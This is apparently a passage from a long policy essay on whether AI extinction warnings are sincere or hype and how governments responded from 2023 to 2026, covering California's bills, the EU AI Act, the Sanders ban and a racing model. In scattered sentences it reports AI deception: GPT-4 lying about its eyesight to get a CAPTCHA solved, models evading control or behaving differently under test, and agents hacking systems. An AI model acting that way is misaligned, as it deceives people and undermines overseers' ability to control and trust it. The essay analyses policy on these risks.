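There is some evidence of exaggeration. OpenAI's 2023 system card for GPT-4, a document describing the model's training and failures, reported that the model pretended to have poor eyesight to get a human worker to solve a test meant to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI* (2026) points out that the card left out the prompts and interventions of the people running the experiment. The historian Yuval Noah Harari and others have repeated the story, and Quanta suggests that this publicity may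 be better than any paid advertising.

The omission made the story more frightening than the facts, but it doesn't show OpenAI's motive. Better evidence would be internal messages in which staff planned the effect, or an experiment in which corporate buyers saw the same product with and without a warning. If the warning made buyers willing to pay more, it would work as advertising, whatever the company intended.

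Anthropic's decision in April 2026 not to make its Claude Mythos Preview model generally available is harder to interpret, because it fits both a sincere explanation and a cynical one. The company gave the model's large increase in capabilities as its reason. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute places the announcement in a long line of statements by executives that their products are dangerous, which it says help hold off regulators. Withholding a product reduces sales, whereas advertising is usually meant to increase them. But scarcity can add to a product's prestige, and Anthropic still gave selected organisations access.

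### Escaping rules or writing them

Critics who say the warnings serve companies' political interests make two conflicting claims. One is that the warnings help companies avoid regulation, and the other is that they help companies obtain regulation that hurts competitors.

Alex Hanna and Emily Bender take the first view in Scientific American's *AI Causes Real Harm. Let’s Focus on That over the End-of-Humanity Hype*. They argue that corporate labs produce pseudoscientific reports that "misdirect regulatory attention to imaginary scenarios", while AI contributes to wrongful arrests, housing discrimination and the underpayment of workers. They call the voluntary commitments AI companies made to President Biden in 2023 "toothless". In RealClearWorld, Joe Buccino, a consultant and retired army colonel, describes another way to avoid regulation. People who believe that only AI developers can understand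 AI may also believe that only developers can regulate it. He responds that aviation regulators don't need to build aircraft.

Kayser-Bril (2026), in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, compares AI companies with tobacco companies. In December 1953, the heads of several American cigarette companies met at the Plaza Hotel in New York and decided to respond to the evidence against smoking by calling for more research. AI companies, he argues, instead fill the debate with possible future risks. This difference weakens his charge as much as it supports it, because doubt about whether smoking kills gives a government a reason to wait, whereas a prediction that AI may kill everyone gives it a reason to act. The strategy would work only if officials neglected present dangers to focus on distant ones, and there is little evidence that they do.

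The opposite account is a version of regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it is supposed to control. A licence that cost every developer $10 million a year would take 0.1 per cent of revenue from a company that takes in $10 billion, but half from one that takes in $20 million. A rule that required developers to monitor or withdraw every copy of a model would also amount to a ban on open models.

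Sam Altman's behaviour in May 2023 gave both accounts some support. He suggested to the US Senate that a new agency should license the most powerful models, but asked legislators not to hold back small companies and open-source developers. He also warned that OpenAI might leave the European Union if its rules were too burdensome. Finding out which account is right requires looking at what companies asked for when legislators were writing a particular law, and at who would have borne the cost.

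### A bid for exceptional measures

The charge about experts and security officials draws on the theory of securitisation rather than on claims about what companies want. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*. Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025) explains that someone with authority makes a securitising move by declaring that a thing people value, called the referent object, faces an urgent threat to its survival. The move is a bid for emergency measures outside the ordinary rules of politics, and it succeeds only if the relevant audience, such as voters or a legislature, accepts it. After September 2001, for example, governments used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and the suspension of civil rights, although traffic accidents kill more people each year than terrorism does.

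Under securitisation theory, a securitised threat can still be real. Some of the theory's critics want governments to securitise climate change because they consider it dire enough to need emergency powers. Showing that a warning about AI is a securitising move therefore doesn't refute the warning, but it does give listeners a reason to ask which ordinary rules the speaker wants to set aside.

To prove the charge, critics would need to find decisions that a legislature would normally make in public, but that officials made in secret or without the usual debate because survival was supposedly at stake. Evidence that experts have influence is not enough. Bareis and colleagues note that the president of the European Commission repeated the extinction warning to the European Parliament in 2023, and that Yoshua Bengio became chair of a working group on the EU's code of practice for general-purpose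 AI in 2024. They also note that the Center for AI Safety helped draft SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety testing. That is considerable influence for a small non-profit, but legislators debated and amended the bill in public, as they normally would, before the governor vetoed it.

People have used the claim that AI threatens survival to support two almost opposite policies.

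| | Halting development | Winning a race |
|---|---|---|
| What needs protection | Humanity | The nation and its allies |
| Where the danger comes from | AI that nobody can control | A rival state that builds advanced AI first |
| Example of a measure | A ban on training the most powerful systems | A government crash programme to build them |

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, found both uses in 25 American texts by officials, technical experts and journalists. They classify the Center for AI Safety's statement as an attempt to securitise AI on behalf of humanity. The statement mentions extinction, calls for action, and compares AI with nuclear war. However, it names no emergency measure, and a government can make something a "priority" just by funding it. The Future of Life Institute's call for a pause fits securitisation theory better,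 because it asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies didn't stop.

The other use appears in *Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI and later founded an AI investment firm. He presents the United States as the defender of a free world under threat from China. That same year, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence.

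An official who accepts the case for an AI race will find it hard to support a halt, because stopping would look like surrender. The political scientist Nathan Sears studied earlier dangers and concluded that attempts to protect all of humanity tend to fail when great powers treat the danger as a matter of national security. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies his finding to *Situational Awareness*. By persuading officials that AI could decide humanity's fate, people who warn of extinction may also persuade them that their own country must have it first.

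Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells think national security sometimes serves humanity's interests. If a government fears that terrorists will use AI to make biological weapons, it may force developers to add safeguards that protect people everywhere. Even rivalry can have this effect. The United States might require AI companies to guard their models against Chinese spies, which would also protect them from criminals. But the researchers warn that a country falling behind might attack its rival's data centres.

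They also point out that many proposed rules don't need securitisation. Biden's 2023 executive order required the developers of very large models to report their training methods and test results, and governments routinely ask as much of drug companies and airlines. But a system for the state to register, monitor and control every AI above a certain ability would probably need an emergency justification. Both researchers work for an organisation concerned with global catastrophic risks, which supported the study, so their preference for ordinary politics doesn't come from indifference to extreme danger.

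A citizen can therefore worry about extinction without supporting emergency powers. The charge is strong against anyone who uses the danger to avoid a public debate, whether they want to stop AI or build it faster, but weak against someone who asks a legislature for reporting rules.

### Three stories with one remedy each

Warnings can also shift power without any emergency law, by making one policy look like the only option. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) analyses three manifestos from rival camps. One is by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Nate Soares heads. The others are by Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who wants faster AI development, and by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), where Hanna is director of research. The paper compares the future each text describes, the people and values it favours, the role it gives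 to science, and how much freedom to change course it attributes to people.

The three texts predict very different futures. MIRI expects superintelligent AI to destroy humanity unless governments agree on a global "off switch". Andreessen expects technology and free markets to solve every material problem unless regulators obstruct them. DAIR expects AI to entrench inequality unless the communities it affects gain control over research, including the right to refuse a harmful system. Yet Oldenburg and Papyshev find that all three treat the future as fixed unless people adopt the writer's remedy. MIRI's remedy would give power to governments and technical experts, Andreessen's to entrepreneurs, and DAIR's to community groups.

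AlgorithmWatch's complaint that policies against extinction only look neutral applies to the alternatives too, because people who prefer to talk about present harms also have views about who should be in charge.

Oldenburg and Papyshev call all three texts deterministic, but each writer, like the people who called for a pause, assumes that people can still change the outcome. Their better point is that each text recognises only one way to change it. They examine only one text from each camp and acknowledge that they don't show how such stories reach policymakers.

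That influence is easy to misjudge. Andreessen's ties to Vice President JD Vance are more likely to have hurt the existential-risk agenda than helped it, since he attacks that agenda in his manifesto. Yet Bareis and colleagues write that those ties helped move it to the centre of American policymaking.

As an alternative, Oldenburg and Papyshev want governments to test policies on a small scale, record the harm AI does, compensate victims and revise the rules as evidence comes in. They cite nuclear regulators, who updated safety rules after the accidents at Three Mile Island and Fukushima. They concede that this may not work for the disaster MIRI fears, because nobody could revise the rules after permanently losing control, and they leave the question open. Their approach suits failures from which society can recover, but governments would have to act on evidence from smaller incidents to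 address failures that are irreversible.

### Who warns, and what it costs them

Many people who warn of extinction have no AI company to promote. Bengio is a university professor, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the dangers. In 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a panel on AI's existential threat. Bender and Hanna (2026) criticised him for it on their podcast, in *Bernie Goes Down the X-Risk Rabbithole (with Dr. Nathalie Maréchal)*, but Sanders is a long-standing critic of large corporations and is unlikely to be promoting the industry.

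Others risked money or gave up jobs, which is good evidence that they were sincere, though they could still be wrong. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it. He expected this to cost him shares worth most of his family's wealth, although OpenAI later let him keep them. Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 with a public letter that said "the world is in peril". Buccino rightly complains that the letter doesn't explain what the peril looks like.

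People who leave an AI company can still have an interest in warning about AI, since warnings can bring grants, fame and book sales. Scepticism can bring the same rewards. Bender and Hanna, for example, wrote *The AI Con*, which argues that warnings of doom are another form of hype. Horgan reports in *An AI Critic Talks to a Tech School* that they think such warnings imply people must entrust their fate to the makers of AI. Horgan himself compares AI moguls to mobsters setting up a protection racket. That comparison could fit a company that warns about AI and sells a safer version, but it doesn't fit MIRI, whose proposed off switch would shut down the most valuable work these companies do.

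A speaker's motive can't refute an argument, but it matters when listeners can't check a claim themselves. Hanna and Bender complain that nobody could test OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 solved problems absent from its training data, because OpenAI wouldn't reveal the data. It makes sense to give less weight to a company's claims about its own product until outsiders can check them. That reason doesn't apply to the general argument that people could lose control of AI, since anyone can examine its premises.

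Companies have also lobbied against safety laws. In August 2024 OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047, saying it would slow innovation and drive talent out of the state, and that Congress should handle such risks. The bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, which left out nearly all start-ups. If OpenAI had been warning of extinction to burden smaller rivals, it would have had little reason to fight this bill so openly.

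### The lobbying on Senate Bill 53

A year later, in September 2025, a milder California bill, SB 53, became law. It requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns. The main duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the California legislature, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote to Governor Gavin Newsom. Without naming the bill, he asked California to treat developers as complying with state rules if they had signed the EU's code of practice or made a safety agreement with a federal agency. OpenAI had done both. That November the company said publicly that it treated the risks of superintelligent systems as "potentially catastrophic" and that developers shouldn't face a patchwork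 of rules from fifty states.

Anthropic endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, although it said it would prefer federal rules. Nine days later its chief executive, Dario Amodei, put the chance that things would go really badly with AI at 25 per cent. In January 2026 he published an essay warning of serious risks but, as Buccino notes, rejecting "quasi-religious" thinking about them.

The two companies issued similar warnings but lobbied differently, so a warning is a poor guide to the law a company wants. The simple version of the capture charge fits this case poorly, because the company that backed the bill was accepting duties that small developers would escape. The charge that companies talk about disaster while avoiding rules fits OpenAI better. But OpenAI was asking to follow one set of rules instead of several, as companies in many industries do, and someone can fear superintelligence and still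 think a state law about present models is a bad idea.

Anthropic's position matches its warnings, but it cost the company little. Anthropic had already published the kind of safety framework the law requires, and the law would make competitors publish one too. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company of its size. Anyone who believes there is a 25 per cent chance of disaster should be willing to accept much more expensive rules. Each company's lobbying on a law that could delay its most profitable product would be more revealing.

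## What governments did with the warnings, 2023 to 2026

In the three years after the Center for AI Safety published its statement, governments responded to AI with summits, institutes, laws and speeches. Some of these came within months of the statement, but that timing doesn't show that the warnings caused them. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only six months before the statement, and most governments would probably have done something about AI without the warnings.

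### How to tell whether a warning mattered

To credit a warning with a policy, one should be able to show that officials heard the warning, gave the same reasons for acting, and chose a measure that fits those reasons. Fear of losing control of AI might lead a government to pay experts to test whether models resist being shut down, but it would be a poor explanation for subsidizing chip factories. One also has to consider other possible causes of the policy, such as an incident, lobbying by companies or competition with China.

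Officials choose which reasons to give in public, so this test can mislead. Comparing two decisions by the same official helps, because a reason that really mattered should count in both. The test also applies to harmful effects, so anyone who blames the warnings for a backlash or an arms race has to show that the people responsible were reacting to the warnings.

| Date | Measure | Main reason officials gave | Instrument | Legal force |
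|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | President Biden's executive order | Fraud, bias, job loss, national security | Reports from developers, work by agencies | Binding until January 2025 |
| November 2023 | Bletchley Declaration | Possible catastrophic harm from the most capable models | Shared research, more summits | None |
| November 2023 | UK AI Safety Institute | The state should be able to test models itself | Testing and research | Cannot compel developers |
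| August 2024 | EU AI Act, systemic-risk duties | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | Binding, with fines |
| September 2024 | Veto of California's SB 1047 | The bill singled out models by size, not use | None | Bill failed |
| February 2025 | Vice President Vance's Paris speech | Too much regulation could kill a new industry | Speech | None |
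| September 2025 | California's SB 53 | Protecting the public while industry grows | Published safety plans, incident reports | Binding, with fines |
| September 2026 | Senator Sanders's bill | Existential threat to humanity | Ban and pause | None, in committee |
| September 2026 | White House accord | Companies' responsibilities to Americans | Internal and external auditors | None |
| October 2026 | Super Intelligence Force | Keeping America's lead, studying risks | Report, system for reporting incidents | No new rules |

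### Britain

The British institute is the most plausible product of the warnings. On 26 October 2023 the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the Center for AI Safety's sentence in a speech and said that in the most extreme cases humanity could lose control of AI completely. He then announced an AI Safety Institute to test new models. Testing is a sensible response for a government that doesn't know how large a danger is. Sunak also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate.

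Even here, the warning was only one of the causes. The government had already announced a £100 million taskforce on advanced AI in April 2023, a month before the statement, because it wanted Britain to have its own expertise and benefit from the technology. The institute grew out of that taskforce, so the statement probably had more influence on what the organisation did than on whether it was created.

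At the Bletchley summit the following week, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a declaration. They warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models but did not mention extinction, so governments could sign without deciding whether extinction was a realistic danger. The declaration committed them to little beyond more research and meetings.

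In February 2025 the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and gave it a new criminal misuse team. Ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Officials clearly removed a present harm, bias, from the remit of an organisation that works on extreme harms. This doesn't show that Britain as a whole paid less attention to bias, since equality and data protection regulators were still responsible for it.

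Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute three days after Vance's speech at the Paris summit, where Britain and the United States both declined to sign the final declaration. Ministers may have wanted to please Washington, but the timing alone can't prove it. The institute kept its work on weapons and cyberattacks, so its emphasis changed more than its purpose.

### California's two decisions

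Governor Gavin Newsom decided on two bills about catastrophic AI risk exactly a year apart, so his decisions can be compared. He vetoed the first, SB 1047, on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he agreed with the bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. But he objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, and so might give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models could prove just as dangerous. He also wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their abilities were developing.

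Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice, and they published their report in June 2025. He signed SB 53, also by Wiener, on 29 September. He presented the bill as a way to protect the public while letting the AI industry thrive.

Model size does not seem to have been Newsom's decisive objection to SB 1047, because he signed SB 53, which applies only to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. The bills differed more in what they required of developers. SB 1047 would have required them to be able to shut a model down completely, to hire outside auditors, and not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. SB 53 mostly requires them to publish their plans and report what goes wrong. The new report gave Newsom better evidence, but the lower cost to companies, which had lobbied hard against the first bill, probably mattered at least as much.

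Legislators also made the danger in SB 53 much more specific than extinction. They defined a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as an AI system helping someone make a biological weapon or evading its developer's control. Such a risk is harder for a company to dismiss as science fiction than a warning about extinction, and a court can decide whether an incident qualifies.

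The warnings therefore seem to have influenced the subject of both bills more than the strength of the law that passed.

### The European Union

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The proposal concentrated on uses such as hiring and policing, and had no separate duties for developers of general-purpose models. Member states and the European Parliament added rules for such models during negotiations in 2022 and 2023.

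Under the final law, the Commission presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The developer must then test the model, protect it from theft, reduce any serious risks and report serious incidents. Legislators defined systemic risk broadly enough to include harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole. In the introductory recitals, they also mentioned weapons, models that copy themselves, and problems of control "relating to alignment with human intent".

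That last phrase comes directly from the literature on loss of control, and the duties fit that literature well. The Commission's president had also repeated the extinction warning in public. But member states had begun to discuss general-purpose models before spring 2023, and after ChatGPT's release, a law that left them out would have looked out of date. The warnings probably explain why the list includes loss of control, but they are a weaker explanation for why the EU regulated these models at all. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, so these duties have more force than anything agreed at Bletchley.

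### Washington changes direction

President Biden issued *Executive Order 14110* (2023) two days before the Bletchley summit. Its opening lists fraud, discrimination, bias, disinformation, harm to workers, weaker competition and risks to national security, but does not mention extinction. The opening alone gives no sign that the warnings had any effect.

Officials justified the order as a whole by more familiar harms, but they evidently took the loss of human control seriously enough to include it in a definition. The order required reports on certain powerful models, and one of the dangers that could place a model in this group was that it might evade human control through deception. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) records that the order also built on voluntary commitments from 15 companies, which Apple joined in July 2024.

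President Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, and AGORA, a database of AI policies, now lists the *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use* as defunct. On 11 February 2025, three weeks after the revocation, Vance told the Paris summit that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. He also made the regulatory capture argument, advising governments to ask who would benefit when a large established company requests a safety rule.

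Vance was certainly reacting to talk of safety, but it is less clear that warnings of extinction caused the change of policy. The Republican Party had promised in its 2024 platform to repeal Biden's order, which it said hindered innovation and imposed "Radical Leftwing ideas" on AI. That sounds more like a complaint about rules on bias than about tests for biological weapons. An administration that disliked regulation, wanted to beat China and had promised to undo its predecessor's work would probably have revoked the order even if nobody had mentioned extinction.

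### A ban in Congress

Senator Bernie Sanders's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act matches the warnings most closely, both in its reasons and in the policy it proposes. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban on superintelligence. He announced the bill on 3 September 2026 and introduced it later that month with Representative Greg Casar. "AI is an existential threat to humanity," he said in a release reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*.

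The bill would also pause the development of advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years. The government could force companies to dissolve, which the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

The main rival explanation is that companies disclosed hacking by AI agents in the summer. Sanders's office said these incidents made the bill necessary, according to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026). NDTV's *Bernie Sanders' New Bill Can Send OpenAI, Anthropic CEOs To Jail* (2026) reports that he also cited a July warning from more than 1,000 scientists at AI companies.

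Sanders was already worried about AI before these incidents. In March he and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had announced a bill to halt the building of AI data centres, which they said would "ensure the safety of humanity" (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*). The incidents may explain why he moved from a pause on building to a permanent ban on a kind of system. Sanders's *AI poses unprecedented threats. Congress must act now* lists the fear of a superintelligent AI that controls the planet alongside worries about jobs, children and the environment, so that fear was never his only reason.

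The bill also shows how hard it is to write an abstract danger into criminal law. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as any system that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could disempower humanity. Their release describes a system that exceeds humans across *most* domains. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists more specific criteria from the bill, including the ability to speed up AI research, break into secured systems, and keep running when a person tries to shut the system down.

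These descriptions would cover different systems. A prosecutor could argue that some models already match people across a broad range of tasks, and the agents that hacked Hugging Face showed they could break into other people's computers. A developer would want to know which description applied before risking 20 years in prison. The specific criteria are better for this purpose because engineers can test for them, though a system could meet one of them without being able to overthrow anyone.

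The sponsors chose a simpler threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations for the temporary pause (Landes, 2026, *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban as Democrats Prepare to Take Control*). The EU uses the same threshold to decide which models need attention, but it requires developers who pass it to test the model and report incidents, while the Sanders bill would require them to stop.

*Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Los Angeles Times, 2026) gave the bill little chance of passing in a Congress that had struggled to agree on much milder rules. The bill was still in committee in November. Unless Congress passes it before the session ends in January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

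### The accord and the Super Intelligence Force

Six days after Sanders introduced his bill, Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia signed a voluntary accord on AI. It relies mainly on internal and external auditors to assess safety, according to the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). Trump called the accord "morally binding".

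Trump had dismissed concern about AI's dangers as a hoax only weeks earlier, so he probably hadn't accepted the reasons behind the warnings. The summer's incidents and the companies' own requests for oversight better explain the voluntary accord. Biden had also obtained voluntary promises, although he took the danger more seriously. Presidents with opposite views of a risk can both choose voluntary agreements because they are quick, need no vote in Congress and require little of companies. Such an accord is therefore weak evidence of whether a government believed a warning.

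On 4 October Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force, under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. The name follows his 29 September order telling federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" wherever the law allows. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the order also calls for a proposed federal definition of the term. For now the executive branch uses the term for AI in general, while Sanders would make it a crime to build superintelligence.

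The charter that the task force adopted on 15 October gave it 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to settle how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, reports that the task force asked the president's science advisers to study three subjects: cybersecurity and infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and "model control and accountability". One of the task force's leaders will build a system through which companies can warn the government early about hacks and other problems. The task force did not discuss any new laws or rules at the meeting.

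The phrase "model control" suggests that the worry about losing control has reached even an administration whose president mocks it. But the task force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications, which officials could find alarming without a theory of superintelligence. AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) quotes Clayton giving a different reason for the government's work, that "the risk of not being first is high", particularly because of America's adversaries.

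The Department of Justice set up its own task force in October and announced it in November. Its aims are to protect American AI from foreign states and criminals, coordinate prosecutions and advise on laws that promote AI "without burdensome regulation", according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The purposes described in the article do not include preventing an AI system from escaping its developer.

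### What the new Congress can do

Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so the Democrats must win over four Republicans. Overriding a presidential veto takes two-thirds of each house, so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

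Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, argues that legislators should settle for light regulation given the likely veto. He writes for the Cato Institute, which favours small government, so he would presumably give the same advice without the veto. His argument is still reasonable as a prediction.

The FRONTIER Act, which the Republican Jay Obernolte introduced in June, tests how much the two parties can agree on. It would require audits, safety assessments and incident reports. It would also let the commerce secretary suspend work on a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk", according to Crowell & Moring. A government could use that power to address loss of control without banning anything in advance, but it would have to identify a particular model. By November the Democrat Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill and might go ahead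 without Obernolte. Lau and colleagues say that her version would leave stricter state laws in place and require developers to disclose when AI systems help build their successors.

Legislators can act in some ways without a new law. More than two dozen House members from both parties formed a caucus on AI safety, which plans to investigate quickly when a system goes wrong. House Democratic committee leaders have asked five companies to tell Congress about safety incidents within 48 hours, as National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) reports. The committee leaders will also be able to issue subpoenas from January.

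Warnings are only one source of this activity. Voters were also angry about data centres. In late October the *New York Times* reported that American intelligence officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for China, and Congress began to push for tighter limits on chip exports. According to National Law Review, chip controls and rules on children's online safety have the best chance of becoming law. Chip controls might slow the development of dangerous AI in China, but their supporters mostly want to keep an advantage over a rival, so it would be a mistake to credit the controls to the Center for AI Safety.

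Sanders has kept making the argument about extinction risk more directly. In early December he told the Senate that it was "insane" to keep building a technology that many experts say people can't control, and called for the government to treat AI as a national emergency. His appeal resembles a securitising move more than anything in the 2023 statement does, but he made it in a public debate, for a bill his colleagues can reject.

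### Why officials find such warnings hard to use

Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder who has long worked on its policy, offers an explanation for why the response has been small relative to the danger. In *Import AI 410*, Clark (2025) calls policy based on the possible end of the world "eschatological". He thinks people who work on it often don't realise how crazy they sound.

He imagines a senior official who starts the day worrying about a land war in Europe, rising prices, conflict between America and China, and 17 groups planning attacks. Then an earnest young person with a PhD says that something like a god will arrive in two years and that everyone will die unless the official deals with it now.

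An official first has to learn about the subject, which takes time away from other work, such as helping constituents with medical problems. Some experts say current AI is mostly hype. Others say it is very important and the government should leave it alone, and others say it will probably kill everyone. Each group thinks the others have the wrong priors, meaning the beliefs people bring to new evidence. The official can't settle this by consulting more experts. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 collaboration, people who studied one another's arguments for weeks barely changed their views.

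Clark then goes through the options and what each would cost.

- Export controls hurt a large industry and increase tension with other countries.
- A new institute needs money or staff that other parts of government also want.
- Voluntary commitments require negotiation with companies that have more people working on the subject and better information. If the official succeeds, critics will say that the companies have captured the government.
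- Laws use up the most political support. Opponents will call them too weak or too strong, and will examine the results for years.

If the official does all of this and it works, no disaster happens. But most people never knew about the danger, and most of those who did never believed in it, so nobody can easily tell whether the policies helped. When the official asks the young person with the PhD, they say that these were the minimum steps, that they gained some time, and that the danger has grown.

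Clark's account fits the order in which governments acted. They mostly began with declarations, voluntary promises and institutes, and those that later passed laws asked for information before they restricted anything. Amodei similarly recalls that most policymakers were hard to persuade while AI still looked like an ordinary consumer product, and admits that the right policies would have been hard to design at that stage.

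However, both men work for a company that these policies would regulate. Weak policy also has causes other than difficulty. Newsom understood SB 1047 well enough to explain at length why he opposed it. Companies' lobbying and fear of losing business can produce the same cautious choices as confusion, and Clark says more about the official's workload than about pressure from companies.

Governments also get less feedback about extinction than about the steps on the way to it. A government can count the flaws that its testers find before a model's release, or see whether companies report incidents on time, but it can't count the extinctions that a policy prevented. SB 53 and the EU's duties both create such records. An official who chooses such a measure can learn within a year or two whether companies comply, though not whether it has made humanity safer.

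### Institutions or a race

People who think the warnings did some good can point to Britain, California and the EU, where officials used ideas from them. In California and the EU, the result was binding law. British government testers later ran the malicious-code experiment that Paul Christiano cited. Evidence from such tests has made the debate less abstract.

People who think the warnings led mostly to statements rather than action can point to the Bletchley Declaration and the White House accord, neither of which is binding. Biden's order had legal force but lasted only 15 months. No government in the table has stopped a company from building an AI system on the grounds that it might cause extinction. That record would be damning if the danger is as great as Sanders thinks but fairly sensible if it is small, so the lack of drastic action doesn't by itself show that the warnings failed.

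The evidence for a backlash is mixed. Trump was responding directly to the warnings when he talked of a hoax, but he then signed an accord on the subject and set up a task force to study it. His administration's most important decision against regulation, repealing Biden's order, had other causes.

The claim that warnings encourage racing is harder to judge. Clayton's remark about being first seems to support it, but he was talking about competition with China, which was a reason for American policy long before the warnings of 2026. Showing that the warnings made the race worse would require evidence that officials became more eager to race after hearing them.

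*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that warnings could have the opposite effect. It models two states that each decide whether to race towards superintelligence or pause. A state can win safely, lose safely, or suffer a catastrophe together with its rival. The model gives a safe win the value 1 and assumes that racing brings a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The most important quantity, C, is how bad a state thinks a catastrophe would be compared with how good it would be to win.

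In a simplified example, two equally capable states compete, and the loser gets nothing. If both race or both pause, each has an even chance of winning. If only one races, it wins nine times in ten. Each state that races adds its own 15 per cent risk.

- If the rival pauses, pausing is worth 0.5 and racing is worth 0.85 × 0.9 − 0.15C. Pausing is better if C is above about 1.8.
- If the rival races, pausing is worth 0.85 × 0.1 − 0.15C and racing is worth 0.7225 × 0.5 − 0.2775C. Pausing is better if C is above about 2.2.

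Both states race when C is below 1.8, and both pause, even without an agreement, when it is above 2.2. In between, each should do whatever it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. In the full model, one state can also be ahead, in which case it may pause while the other races to catch up.

At the example's assumed risk of 15 per cent, a pause seems the obvious choice, because extinction would surely be more than twice as bad as losing a race. If officials instead think the risk is 1.5 per cent, C has to be about 26 before they would pause, and if they think it is 1 in 10,000, about 4,000. The model gives no reason to pause to a government that considers the danger imaginary.

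Roussel and colleagues believe the perceived harm of losing control is rising, and cite open letters, statements by scientists and opinion polls. These show what researchers and the public think, but governments make the decision. Two members of the team are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban, and the paper has not been peer reviewed.

A warning can also change more than C. Someone who hears that AI could overpower humanity may infer that it could overpower a rival country, which makes losing the race seem worse and a pause less attractive. In the example, a state whose rival paused would also pause only if C were above 1.8. If the loser still got half the value of winning, that threshold would fall to about 0.4. Warnings are therefore more likely to encourage restraint if they persuade officials that nobody, including whoever built the system first, could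 control it.

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to hold a dialogue on AI and set up a channel for reporting incidents. If both governments came to think racing was dangerous but each feared the other would carry on, these contacts could help them trust each other to pause. So far neither has promised to pause anything.

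## Turning a claim about extreme risk into a policy question

Governments responding to warnings about AI have to decide before the evidence is complete. The International AI Safety Report, a scientific review chaired by Yoshua Bengio, calls this the "evidence dilemma". AI systems gain abilities quickly, while evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Acting early may entrench measures that don't work, but waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm.

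The evidence is slow to arrive partly because AI models are hard to test. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, a press release for the report's second edition, warns that models can change their behaviour to suit the context, so a good test result may not predict what happens in use. Waiting for the evidence also delays building regulators. The legal research group LawAI assumes building them will take years, and concludes that society can't wait to start until AI is already transforming the world.

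The review makes no specific policy recommendations, as the Australian Department of Industry points out, so governments have to decide for themselves how to handle the dilemma. It is less severe for measures such as registration rules, because a legislature can repeal a pointless rule but nobody can recall a dangerous model after people have copied it.

### Preparing for shocks

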